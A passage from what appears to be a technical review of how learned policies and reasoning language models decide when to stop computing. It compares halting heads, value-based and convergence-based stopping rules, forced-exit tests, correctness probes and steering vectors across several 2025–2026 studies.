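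Changing these channels redirected the agent's next move in 88% of trials, so a tester could use them to check whether the agent waits because a plan is bad or because it is unsettled. The tester would write in a complete plan with strong signals that ends in failure, such as one that puts a box on a target where it blocks another box. In a separate trial on the same level, the tester would write in a correct plan with weak signals. If the agent waits on the bad plan and proceeds with the good one, something in the network assesses quality. If it proceeds with the bad plan and waits on the good one, its waiting depends on how settled the plan is. The tester would have to keep the edits in place throughout, because the network often repairs a bad plan once the interference stops.

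Even a positive result would not separate quality from expected gain. To separate them, the tester could add thinking steps just before the agent starts a cycle, and add the same number at other moments on equally hard levels. If the agent cycles when extra time is most useful, the steps added before cycles should help it solve more levels that it would otherwise fail. The tester could also measure how much the cycles help by preventing them and forcing the agent to continue with its plan.

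Unsolvable levels could serve as the hopeless case. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that once a level becomes unsolvable, the agent walks in cycles until time runs out. It has no way to quit and receives the same penalty for every move, so circling adds no extra penalty, even though the agent appears to gain nothing by waiting. If it could quit and avoid the remaining penalties, an agent that weighs gains against penalties should leave an unsolvable level at once but still wait on a solvable one where its current plan is just as bad.

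## Policies that refine a decision before acting: what tests of their stopping show

Salla and Stepputtis built the compact network from the opening example for agents that learn from the return, as the planners above do. In their method, Adaptive Internal Computation (AIC), the agent has no model of the world to consult. They also tested forced exits and compared AIC with untrained stopping rules, two tests missing from the metacontroller study.

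### One choice of depth and action

AIC treats the stopping depth and the action as a single choice. Every step d has its own action head, which gives the probability π_d(a) of taking action a if the network stops there. The probability of stopping at step d and taking action a is

P(d, a) = p_d · π_d(a)

where p_d is the chance of stopping at exactly step d, which follows from the halting signals h_1, h_2, … as in PonderNet. The eighth step gets whatever probability remains, because the network has to stop there. In the opening example, the chance of stopping at the second step was 0.4. If the action head there gives an action a probability of 0.7, the joint probability is 0.28.

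Salla and Stepputtis train the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO compares the return that followed each recorded choice with the return expected from that state. It makes the choice more likely if the return was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. Since the choice includes the depth, a good result after a stop at the second step pushes h_1 down and h_2 up, and makes the action itself more likely. The full loss is

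loss = PPO loss + λ_V · (average squared error of the value predictions) + τ · (expected depth / 8)

τ is again the penalty on computation. It is set to 0.01, so one more expected step adds 0.00125 to the loss. The weight λ_V is 0.5.

Salla and Stepputtis derive the effect of changing one halting signal, h_d, in an idealized case where the return at each depth is fixed. Raising h_d improves the objective when the return from stopping at depth d is higher than the average return from continuing, minus the penalty for the extra steps. Adding the same amount to the return at every depth doesn't change this effect, just as the constant cancels in PonderNet's loss. The objective therefore favors the cost trade-off account, although in practice the actions change during training and the halting head learns from noisy returns.

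### Value predictions that do not decide the stop

At every step, a value head predicts the return, and the loss uses these predictions. The halting head's only input is the state, so the network does not check whether the predicted return is high or has stopped rising when it decides to stop. Salla and Stepputtis prove that replacing the value heads' outputs in a trained network with arbitrary numbers would not change when it stops or how it acts.

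During training, the value heads' loss shapes the state that the halting head uses. The state may therefore contain information about the expected return, and the halting head may have learned to use it. But even if AIC tended to stop when predicted value was high, the prediction itself could not be the cause.

The predictions would also be a poor guide to expected gain, because all eight value heads learn to predict the same number, the return estimated from what followed the action the agent took. Suppose the action available after one step always earns 0, the action available after two steps always earns 1, and the agent stops at the second step in 70% of its training runs. Both heads then learn to predict 0.7, so the difference between them is zero, although the second step increases the return by 1.

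### Adaptive and fixed depth

Salla and Stepputtis tested AIC on twelve tasks, including simulated robots, mazes, grid worlds and one text classification task. AIC ran an average of 3.3 of the eight possible steps. For comparison, they trained policies that always run one, two, four or eight steps. AIC had a higher mean reward than the best fixed policy on seven tasks and a lower one on four. On the remaining task, both earned the maximum. Only three of AIC's seven advantages were statistically significant.

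These comparisons mix the effect of choosing how many steps to run for each decision with the effect of running more steps overall. In PickCube, a task in which a robot arm picks up a cube, adding adaptive stopping to a one-step policy raised the reward from 0.421 to 0.472. A separately trained policy that always ran four steps reached 0.491. The gain from adaptive stopping is therefore weak evidence that the halting signal identified the decisions that benefit from more steps.

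In FourRooms, a grid world, the signal seems to be a poor guide to when to stop. AIC stopped after 2.4 steps on average and earned 0.951, while a fixed eight-step policy earned 0.973. Taking fewer steps explains at most part of the gap, because fixed policies with the same average depth as AIC also did better at all twenty combinations of price and value weight that Salla and Stepputtis tried. AIC trailed these policies by 1.8 percentage points at the default setting and by 0.7 at the best one, which had the lowest price.

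Some evidence suggests that the penalty on computation, τ, affects depth. On the text task, a network trained with τ at 0.003 ran 4.1 steps on average, compared with 3.1 at the default of 0.01. As in the ACT studies, though, the whole policy differed, not only its halting head.

### Other stopping rules

Salla and Stepputtis also replaced the halting head of the trained AIC network with four untrained rules. One is a confidence threshold, which stops when the entropy of the action probabilities is low enough. Another stops when the action probabilities barely change from one step to the next, and a third when the value prediction barely rises. The fourth stops at random, with the same probability at every step.

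They also trained two other policies with their own halting mechanisms. One uses ACT. The other has a halting head that learns only to predict whether the next step will leave the action probabilities nearly unchanged. Its training does not reward higher returns or penalize extra steps, so the head is a learned convergence detector.

The table gives the mean reward and, in brackets, the average number of steps. In StackCube a robot arm stacks cubes, in AntMaze a four-legged robot crosses a maze, and in RTE the network decides whether one text follows from another.

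| Stopping rule | StackCube | AntMaze | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC's halting head | 0.458 (3.77) | 0.521 (3.15) | 0.833 (3.07) |
| ACT | 0.452 (4.80) | 0.520 (3.54) | 0.830 (3.42) |
| Learned convergence detector | 0.453 (4.75) | 0.521 (3.65) | 0.830 (3.33) |
| Action probabilities barely change | 0.438 (3.42) | 0.497 (2.85) | 0.811 (3.04) |
| Confidence threshold | 0.422 (3.86) | 0.463 (3.07) | 0.762 (3.23) |
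| Value prediction barely rises | 0.407 (3.86) | 0.468 (3.14) | 0.796 (2.93) |
| Random stopping | 0.416 (3.55) | 0.482 (2.12) | 0.793 (1.30) |

The confidence threshold ran about as many steps as AIC's own head but earned clearly less. On AntMaze and RTE it did worse than random stopping, which used fewer steps. AIC's halting signal is therefore not just a restatement of how certain the action probabilities are. On RTE the gap is about 20 of the 277 test examples, and there the action probabilities are ordinary confidence in a right-or-wrong answer. (In a control task, a policy may spread its probabilities over several actions simply because they are equally good.)

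This counts against one version of the self-assessment account, in which the signal repeats the network's output confidence. The head could still estimate the action's quality from the state, and do so more accurately than the output probabilities do. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the untrained rules because, as in PonderNet, each step's output is trained mainly on the inputs where the network stops at that step. On RTE, comparing the halting signal with the accuracy of the answer at each step would directly test whether the head estimates quality.

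The learned convergence detector earned almost the same reward as AIC. Over seven tasks, the two differed by more than two standard errors only on StackCube and possibly FourRooms, where AIC's low depth came with a lower reward than ACT's. Because the detector does nearly as well without estimating the quality of the action or the gain from continuing, AIC's good results are not evidence that its head estimates either one. The detector used more steps, averaging 4.20 over all twelve tasks compared with AIC's 3.32. A price on computation would produce this difference, because an action can keep changing without improving enough to justify more steps. But ACT also has a price and used 4.26 steps, so the number of steps saved depends on more than whether a price exists.

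### Cutting deep decisions short

To test whether AIC runs longer where the extra steps matter, Salla and Stepputtis forced a trained policy to stop early. They recorded the depth of every decision, then ran the policy again and made it act after the first step whenever its depth would have been at or above the 75th percentile. On the nine tasks where AIC had beaten the fixed policy tuned for the eight-step limit, the reward fell by 0.0894 on average.

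The first control interrupted the same number of decisions, chosen at random, and the reward fell by 0.0430. Subtracting this drop removes the effect of the number of interruptions and leaves a difference of 0.0463.

But stopping at the first step also removes more steps from deep decisions than from random ones. In PickCube, each interrupted deep decision lost 4.80 steps and each random one lost 2.47. The second control interrupted random decisions until it had removed the same total number of steps as the targeted test. The reward then fell by 0.0776, so most of the original difference came from the amount of computation removed. The remaining difference is 0.0118.

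| Test | Fall in reward | Targeted fall minus this |
|---|---|---|
| Deep decisions stopped after one step | 0.0894 | |
| Same number of random decisions | 0.0430 | 0.0463 |
| Random decisions with the same number of steps removed | 0.0776 | 0.0118 |

The second control is strict because many of the decisions it interrupts are deep. In PickCube, deep decisions are 35% of the total but account for about 68% of all steps after the first (0.35 × 4.80 / 2.47). About 68% of the steps removed at random therefore come from the same deep decisions that the targeted test interrupts. If the losses add up, the falls of 0.1062 and 0.0843 on this task imply that removing a step from a deep decision does nearly three times as much harm as removing one from a shallower decision. The difference of 0.0118 thus understates how much better AIC's choice is than an arbitrary one.

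This correction can't establish a difference on the tasks where none remained. The targeted fall was clearly larger than the equal-work fall on seven of the twelve tasks. On HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot) and three goal-reaching tasks, the two agreed to within 0.004. Those four results are evidence only that the policy needs its steps, not that it needs them where it ran them.

Salla and Stepputtis suggest a further control: shuffling the recorded depths among the decisions. This would change only which decision gets which depth, keeping the total number of steps and the full set of depths the same.

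Even a clear result would not distinguish the two accounts, since both predict longer runs on inputs like C. Distinguishing them requires decisions like B or D.

### What two more steps would have gained

Salla and Stepputtis analyzed 25,000 PickCube decisions to measure how much AIC could have gained by continuing when it stopped. They divided the task into phases and measured how the remaining return changed when they made the policy run two steps more than it had chosen or stop after one step.

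| Phase | Share of decisions | Average steps | Two more steps | Stop after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 56% | 1.8 | +0.005 | −0.004 |
| Grasp and contact | 15% | 5.7 | +0.046 | −0.061 |
| Lift | 15% | 4.9 | +0.038 | −0.047 |
| Stabilization and recovery | 15% | 6.2 | +0.053 | −0.069 |

Depth rises with the benefit of computation, as it should if the stopping signal weighs that benefit against a penalty on computation. The third column of numbers fits this account less well. Two more steps add only 0.0025 to the loss, but in the last three phases their gain would have been at least 15 times as large. A head that compared gain with penalty accurately would not have stopped there. The comparison is rough, because PPO rescales returns during training and the loss and the return may not share a unit. Still, the penalty can hardly explain these early stops. When Salla and Stepputtis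 varied τ from 0 to 0.1 on this task, the reward stayed between 0.4897 and 0.4904, so even a policy with no penalty on extra steps did not achieve the gain.

The policy stopped while there was still much to gain, as a confidence rule does on input D. A head that had learned to estimate gain badly would do the same, and the phase data don't show that the actions were already good when the policy stopped. A convergence detector fits less well, since an action that two more steps would improve this much has presumably not settled.

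Another result suggests that bad estimates are at least part of the reason. Salla and Stepputtis ran the trained PickCube network with a stopping rule that used information from the simulator, including whether the gripper was touching the cube, and the reward rose from 0.493 to 0.676. This rule did not have to match AIC's number of steps, so some of the improvement may come from more computation. But the network could evidently produce much better actions within the same eight-step limit than it did when its halting head decided when to stop.

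### A stopping rule that does use predicted value

*Learning When to Stop* (Salla, Saravanan and Stepputtis, 2026) presents an earlier method from the same group, Prefix-Optimal Generative Policies (POGP), which makes the opposite choice about value. It has no halting head and uses value predictions to decide when to stop. POGP is a diffusion policy that starts from a random action and removes noise from it in up to 20 steps.

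After each step, a value network predicts the unfinished action's prefix value, the return the agent can expect if it runs all remaining steps and takes the resulting action. The policy stops when this prediction has risen by no more than 1% of its size for two steps in a row. A small network then estimates the finished action from the unfinished one.

Salla and colleagues call the rise in the prediction the marginal gain of a denoising step, but the definition of the prefix value makes this doubtful. Their denoising process is deterministic after the random start, so the finished action is already determined at the first step. The true prefix value is therefore the same at every step, as they point out. With a perfect value network, the rise would always be zero and the policy would stop as soon as the rule allowed, however rough the unfinished action was.

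So the rule responds to changes in an imperfect estimate. Denoising continues while the value network's prediction keeps rising, and stops once the prediction settles or falls. This is a convergence check on predicted value. It is not a confidence threshold either, because denoising stops whether the prediction settles at a low or a high return. The level of the prediction matters only through the 1% margin, which scales with it.

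Forced exits on HalfCheetah support this reading. Under its own stopping rule, POGP ran 6.8 steps on average. When Salla and colleagues made it stop after two steps, it kept 99.0% of its full 20-step return, compared with 98.8% after seven and 99.0% after fifteen. On average, then, the steps after the second brought no measurable gain, but the policy still ran them under its own rule. This result depends on training the early actions to be usable. Without that training, the policy kept only 77.7% of the return when forced to stop after two steps, and it ran 19.8 steps under its own rule.

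A few decisions could need many steps without changing the average much. In another test, Salla and colleagues pushed the running robot backward by suddenly changing its speed by 2.5 meters per second. POGP went from 3–5 steps per action to 15–20 while the robot recovered, then returned to its earlier level. The increase may mean that the agent detects when it is in trouble, but we would also expect it if the value network gives unsteady predictions in unusual states. Forcing POGP to stop early during the recovery would show whether the additional steps helped.

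Salla and Stepputtis compared the two methods on four simulated walking and running robots, using the same diffusion policy and a limit of eight steps. The returns were practically equal, and AIC used 22–28% fewer steps. A halting head that receives no value prediction did as well here as a rule based on one.

### When predicted cost falls but success does too

All these rules use signals from inside the network, which can be wrong about the world. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, studied this problem in agents that plan with a learned world model. They started from expected free energy, a quantity from neuroscience that combines progress toward a goal with information gain. The agent compares an image of the present with an image of the goal and samples 300 possible action sequences. It predicts where each would lead, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes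 score best, and samples new sequences similar to those. It can repeat this up to 30 times before it acts.

Predicted cost is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, minus a weight times the disagreement among several predictions, which stands in for the information the agent might gain. The main stopping rule sets the weight to zero, so despite its name it depends only on the predicted distance to the goal. The planner has no trained halting head. It stops when its own measure of progress stalls, which the rule defines as the smoothed average cost of the 30 best sequences falling by less than 1% in two successive rounds.

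On tasks where more planning does no harm, the rule saves some computation. In TwoRoom, a navigation task, it reached 88.0% success after an average of 22.0 rounds, compared with 90.0% for the full 30 rounds. A simpler version that follows only the best sequence reached 89.3% after 9.3 rounds. With a different planner on 19 control tasks, stopping when progress stalled kept 98.9% of the best return found with fixed depths.

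In Wall, another navigation task, Zhang and colleagues found that success rose to 57.6% at round 11 and then fell to 35.6% at round 30, while predicted cost continued to fall. The planner was finding action sequences that exploited errors in its world model. The stopping rule treated the falling predicted cost as progress, so planning ran for 29.0 rounds and succeeded 36.4% of the time.

They also prove that no rule of this kind can be safe in general. Their construction uses two situations in which predicted cost falls identically from round to round but success changes differently. The numbers below are an invented example.

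| Rounds of planning | Predicted cost | Success in situation 1 | Success in situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | identical | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 to 19 | identical | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 or more | identical | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A rule based only on the cost must stop at the same round in both situations. If it stops before round 20, it loses 0.4 in situation 2. If it stops at round 20 or later, it loses at least 0.2 in situation 1, so it always loses at least 0.2 in one of them. Choosing at random helps a little. A rule that stops late two times out of three loses about 0.13 on average in each situation, and no random rule can guarantee a smaller average loss in both.

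The proof assumes two situations with identical cost curves, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have found such a pair in Wall or any other task. The proof also covers only rules whose sole input is the cost. A halting head that takes the network's whole state as input might distinguish the two situations, unless the states were also identical.

The Wall result means that tests of the cost trade-off account need to measure expected gain and real gain separately. Forced exits measure the real gain, which was negative after round 11 even though the planner's predicted gain was still positive. A stopping signal that followed predicted gain perfectly would therefore fail a forced-exit test on this task, because the world model's predictions were wrong. A confidence signal based on the plan's predicted cost would have been wrong too, since it would have risen as the plan got worse.

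To detect harmful planning, Zhang and colleagues added a rule that stops planning when disagreement among predictions rises too far above its lowest value so far. On Cube, a block-moving task, the strictest version raised success from 67.0% to 68.7%, but always stopping at round 10 reached 71.3%. A looser version cut success on PushT, a pushing task, from more than 90% to 69.3%. Four other detectors also failed to reliably separate harmful planning from useful planning.

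Correcting the world model helped more. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the model without any data from a corner of TwoRoom, then gave the agent goals in that corner. With 30 rounds of planning, the agent succeeded 37.2% of the time. When the model could learn from the outcome of each action, success rose to 55.2%. Adding the stopping rule lowered success by about four percentage points with or without this learning.

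## Language models that decide when to stop reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They have no halting head, and their reasoning ends when they produce a special end-of-thinking token. The probability the model gives this token at each position is therefore the halting signal, and the number of tokens before it is the exit depth. To force an exit, a tester cuts off the reasoning, adds a phrase such as "The final answer is", and records what the model writes next.

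The probability of the end-of-reasoning marker is harder to interpret than a halting head's output. The marker is only one of many possible next tokens, so its probability can be low just because the model is in the middle of a sentence. Each step also depends on the text already written. If a model writes "wait" after a correct answer, it will probably keep checking, however confident it was in that answer.

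### What training rewards

Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, argue that this reward encourages relevant and accurate reasoning but not brevity. If so, training barely penalizes extra computation. Many smaller models learn by imitation instead. The company DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned "distilled" models on reasoning written by its large model R1. A distilled model learns to stop where R1 would have stopped, so its stopping points may partly be copied from R1.

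Some developers penalize long reasoning during training. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) tried this in *The Halt Vector* on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. On AMC, a set of American competition problems, average reasoning length fell 5.9%, from 6,280 to 5,911 tokens, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%. But the median run got longer, from 4,100 to 4,414 tokens. The reduction came from the longest runs, especially the 6.6% in which the model had reached the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

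The model's probability for the right answer still leveled off near 1,650 tokens, so the experiment resembles the test in which the price changes but the answers stay the same. A stopping signal that depended on both gain and price should have shifted on the many problems where little was left to gain, but in the median run it did not. Jayabahu and Adeleke blame the training method, because a single score for a 5,000-token text carries little information about where to stop. They also cite a published length penalty that cut reasoning by 36% on another set of competition problems with a loss of 2.2 points. The failure may therefore come from their training method rather than from length penalties in general.

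### Reading correctness from the hidden states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, asked whether a model's activations carry information about whether its intermediate answers are correct. They studied five distilled R1 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning. They split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another language model to extract the intermediate answer from each piece and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict this mark from the reasoning model's last-layer state at the end of the piece. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

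The table gives the range of results across the six models when each probe was tested on the kind of problem it was trained on. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH and AIME contain competition mathematics, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Problems | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07–0.17 |
| MATH | 0.03–0.13 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AIME | 0.08–0.14 | 0.10–0.18 |
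| KnowLogic | 0.03–0.10 | 0.15–0.23 |

The calibration error is at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, but the earlier examples suggest that a signal can be well calibrated and still be useless. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had a calibration error of only 0.03, but its other scores imply that it labeled almost every answer as correct, including nearly all the wrong ones. The probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model is more convincing on MATH, where its ranking score was 0.84. Its Brier score there was 0.14, compared with about 0.18 for always predicting the share of right answers in the training data. On KnowLogic, its Brier score was 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the same baseline, and its ranking score was 0.67.

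Some of this success could come from recognizing hard problems, because the probe compares answers to different problems. It was already 65% accurate a tenth of the way into the reasoning, long before the answer appeared, and reached 79% at the end. Jayabahu and Adeleke found an extreme case of this problem when they built a direction that separated the answers of correct runs from those of incorrect runs. It had a ranking score of 0.955 at the embedding layer, where the network has not yet computed anything, so they discarded it because it must have been picking up properties of the text.

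Zhang and colleagues found that a probe did much worse on MATH when used on a Llama model of the same size that had not been trained in long reasoning, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. A firmer test would be to compare right and wrong runs on the same problem, which worked for the Tiny Recursive Model.

How well the probes transferred to other datasets also varied. For the Llama model, a probe trained on MATH worked equally well on GSM8K, but its calibration error on AIME was 0.28. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers well, with a score of 0.81, but had a calibration error of 0.31. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH ranked GSM8K answers barely better than chance.

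Zhang and colleagues then used the probe as a stopping rule for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. Ending the reasoning at the first answer with a predicted probability above 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full runs. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was clearly worse, with about 82.5% accuracy compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

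### Information that is present and information that is used

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about correctness but fail to use it. These are separate claims. The information is present if a probe can read it from the model's states. The model uses it for stopping only if changing it would change when the model stops.

Early exit could save tokens even if the model uses its confidence to decide when to stop, so the savings do not settle the second claim. The model might simply apply a stricter threshold than the tester. If it ended its reasoning only at a confidence of 0.99, a rule with a threshold of 0.85 would still save tokens. To test whether the model uses its confidence, a tester could compare positions where it has just stated an answer and check whether the end marker becomes more likely as the probe's confidence rises. Even if the relation were clear,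 showing that confidence causes the stop would require an intervention.

Boppana and colleagues found a wider gap between when the answer settles and when the model stops reasoning in two much larger models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Their probe predicts which of four options the model will eventually choose, whether or not that option is right, so when the probe's confidence is high, the answer has probably settled. The probe pools the states of all tokens so far, because a linear probe on a single token reached only 32% accuracy, little better than chance, compared with 88% for the pooled probe.

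On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, Boppana and colleagues ended R1's reasoning when the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the model's original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% and saved 50%. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% for the two sets.)

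Reasoning has been called "performative" when the model keeps writing as if it were still working out the question after a probe can read the answer from its states. In 215 of 522 MMLU runs, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. In one such run, about the meaning of "New World Order", R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. If a settled answer were enough to trigger the end marker, R1 should have stopped much sooner, so these runs count against convergence as a sufficient cause of stopping. They also count against a simple confidence threshold, unless R1 had low confidence in answers that it was almost certain to give.

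These results fit the cost trade-off account better than the word "performative" suggests. If stopping early keeps 97% of the performance, the remaining reasoning raised the score by about 3%, setting aside any errors the probe made in reading the answer. Under a reward for correct answers with no penalty for tokens, that gain justifies any number of extra tokens.

Internal confidence also seems to be related to what the model writes. Backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations appeared 0.020 times per step in runs where confidence stayed high and 0.045 times per step in the others. Easy questions could produce both high confidence and fewer changes of course, so the comparison does not establish a cause. Boppana and colleagues also looked for a link in time between shifts in the probe and changes of course in the text, but its direction differed between models and question sets.

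### When the model can already answer

To claim that a model continued "after it knew" the answer, researchers must establish when it knew. The method that takes the least compute is to track the model's probability for the first token of the correct answer. Jayabahu and Adeleke warn that this can measure the expected format of the answer. For example, every answer that is a fraction may start with the same formatting command, so a model can predict the first token without having solved anything. On easy problems, in 93–100% of cases where this measure indicated high confidence, neither the correct answer nor the model's eventual answer had appeared in the reasoning.

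They therefore use forced exits. The forced-answer point is the earliest point at which the model gives the complete correct answer when made to answer. On AMC, forced answers were right 16% of the time with no reasoning and 86% of the time at the point where the measure that needs less compute leveled off. So the high confidence on these harder problems mostly depended on reasoning.

The forced-answer point has its own bias, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a model can have good reason to check an answer that is already right. Some of the reasoning after this point is therefore not wasted. Finding the point also requires knowing the correct answer, so a model could not use it as a stopping rule in deployment.

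In the runs where confidence leveled off, it did so at a median of about 1,650 tokens, while the runs lasted a median of about 3,700. Continuing to the end instead of stopping at the best internal moment turned a right answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and a wrong answer into a right one on only 5.1%. Accuracy on these development problems was 66.4%, and stopping at the best moment would have raised it to 82.3%. A price of zero cannot explain this pattern, because stopping earlier would have been better even if computation were free. The model may have no good estimate of the gain from continuing, or its stops may follow something else, such as the length of the R1 texts it learned to imitate.

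### Confidence and the gain from further reasoning

In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) measured confidence and gain in the same runs. They took 480 runs of the 8-billion-parameter model Nemotron-Nano on AIME 2024, 16 for each of 30 problems, and forced an answer just before every "Wait". Their confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of that answer. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. They do not claim that this score is a calibrated probability of being right.

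Forced answers with higher confidence scores were more often correct, and the score tracked agreement with the model's final answer even more closely. It therefore indicates an answer's stability at least as much as its correctness. Continuing to reason counted as a gain if the final answer corrected a wrong forced answer, and as a loss if it replaced a correct one with a wrong one. The average gain fell sharply as confidence rose and was close to zero at high confidence. Yet after the score first reached 0.95, the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, and in many runs more than 10,000. The smaller model Gemma-4-E2B showed the same trends.

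Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a confidence threshold does as well as a rule based on gain when the gain falls, as it does in these runs, so the runs cannot distinguish the two accounts. Part of the fall is also unavoidable, because answers that are nearly always right have little room to improve. At low confidence, the average mixes problems like group B with problems like group C. The data are also limited to positions where the model wrote "Wait" and continued, so they include no moments at which it stopped.

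Hosseini and colleagues then trained models to predict the score. They cut each run off at some of these points, added a sentence that begins a statement of confidence, and trained the model only on the percentage that completes it. The loss did not include length or stopping, and when used afterwards, the models reasoned as usual and wrote no percentages. The training problems came only from AIME, while the tests included science questions and programming. Average token use still fell by 19.2% for Qwen3-4B and by 10–11% for Nemotron, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B, without a statistically significant change in average accuracy.

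This is the best evidence here that confidence and stopping are connected. To see what causes this connection, Hosseini and colleagues replaced only the training target. The table shows the change in average tokens on AIME 2024.

| What the model learned to predict | Gemma-4-E2B | Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own confidence score | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| How far through the reasoning it was | −7.3% | +1.3% |
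| Whether the answer was right | +5.9% | −2.9% |
| Confidence scores in shuffled order | −0.1% | +4.0% |

If the connection depended on an estimate of correctness, training on correctness should have worked at least as well as training on confidence. Instead, it shortened reasoning only slightly in one model and lengthened it in the other. This favors a link with stability, or with how certain the output is, over one with correctness. But the correctness target had only two values, 100% and 2%, while the confidence target had 50, so the targets differed in granularity as well as meaning. A graded measure of correctness, such as the share of several forced answers that are right, would make a fairer comparison.

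The experiment also does not show that the trained models stop based on their confidence. Training adjusted all the weights in three of the four models, and predicting a percentage may have changed their reasoning in some other way. Intervening on a running model would test this more directly.

### Steering the stop

Jayabahu and Adeleke carried out such an intervention. Researchers can find a direction in a network's state by averaging the states under one condition and subtracting the average under another. They can then test whether the direction affects behavior by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the state while the model runs.

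They compared two directions. The first, the value axis, came from a guessing game and was built using a method that earlier researchers had used to influence how confident another model sounded. The second, the halt vector, is the difference between the model's states after and before it settled on the right answer in the same run. They used the first-token measure to locate that point only because it was easy to compute, and they judged the direction by its effects. The two directions are almost at right angles, so moving the state along one barely changes its position along the other.

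The value axis was slightly better at telling its two conditions apart, with a ranking score of 0.78 compared with 0.76 for the halt vector, but the two had very different effects on stopping. Steering strength in an early layer had a correlation with reasoning length of −0.60 for the halt vector and 0.09 for the value axis. The halt vector worked best in layer 18 of 28, where the correlation was −0.82. A signal that can be read from a network therefore may not control when the network stops.

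Steering shortened the reasoning whether or not the answer was ready. In layer 18, a moderate push along the halt vector made the reasoning 31% shorter, but accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%. Jayabahu and Adeleke suggest that this happens because the vector separates late positions from early ones, so pushing along it makes the model behave as it does near the end of a run. The vector may therefore encode "late in the reasoning" more than "settled on an answer".

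The flat result for the value axis is also limited. It shows that the kind of confidence found in a guessing game does not govern stopping in mathematics. It does not test confidence in a mathematical answer, because the researchers had discarded the direction built from right and wrong answers. Nobody in these studies steered the information that Zhang and colleagues' correctness probes read.

Finally, Jayabahu and Adeleke used 24 problems to train the model to reproduce the effect of steering after the forced-answer point. Without intervention, the trained model reasoned 20–24% less on five sets of new problems, with accuracy changes between −2.0 and +2.7 points. Training with the value axis or a random direction in place of the halt vector either barely shortened the reasoning or lengthened it. The cuts with the halt vector were larger on problems with more reasoning after the forced-answer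 point (correlation 0.70, interval 0.25 to 0.85), so the model had not just learned to stop sooner everywhere. Since the correct answers determined where training placed the stop, any self-assessment in this model would come from training, as it does in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

### Stable answers that are wrong

In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) measure the end marker's margin, the gap between its output score and the highest score of any other token. In the last eight layers of two Qwen3 models, they identify internal values that help keep the reasoning going after an answer but are not needed to complete the answer. Once the model has stated an answer, their method sets these values to zero for a single prediction and compares the rise in the margin with the effect of zeroing random values. If the rise is large enough, the method returns the answer. Otherwise the model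 continues from its unaltered state.

The savings were small, at 2.60% of reasoning tokens on MATH with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.145% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. All 86 answers the intervention accepted on MATH were right, but on MMLU-Pro 71 of 190 were wrong, even though the rule there also required the model to have repeated its answer. The response to the intervention ranked right answers above wrong ones with a score of 0.502, no better than chance.

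Qi and Jiang describe this signal as a sign that the decision is stable and warn against using it to verify answers. On MATH, the answers an 8-billion-parameter model keeps are usually right, so those results alone could make the signal look like a detector of correct answers.

The 190 accepted answers also provide rare evidence about inputs like group B. With more reasoning, none of the 71 wrong answers would have become right, and five of the right answers would have become wrong. The signal thus identified points where continuing would bring no gain or a loss, regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. This is consistent with the signal reflecting convergence or a lack of expected gain, but not self-assessment. However, the models' own halting signal favored continuing at all of these points, so the intervention's result does not explain why the models normally stop.

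### How widely the results apply

These studies use only models with openly available weights, because probing and steering require access to internal states. Several findings are based on a single small model or one type of task.

| Finding | Models | Tasks | Bearing on the halting signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states predict correctness (Zhang and colleagues) | Six; early exit on one | Mathematics, logic; early exit on MATH | Makes self-assessment possible without showing its use |
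| Answers settle long before reasoning ends (Boppana and colleagues) | R1, GPT-OSS-120B, four distilled models | Multiple choice | Against convergence as a sufficient cause; compatible with a price near zero |
| Gain falls as confidence rises (Hosseini and colleagues) | Two | AIME 2024 | Fits confidence and expected gain equally |
| Learning the confidence score shortens reasoning (Hosseini and colleagues) | Four | Mathematics, science, programming | For a link with confidence, though perhaps not with correctness |
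| Steering separates confidence from stopping (Jayabahu and Adeleke) | One | Mathematics | Against one form of confidence as the cause |
| Response to intervention ignores correctness (Qi and Jiang) | One | Multiple choice | Against reading a readiness to stop as self-assessment |

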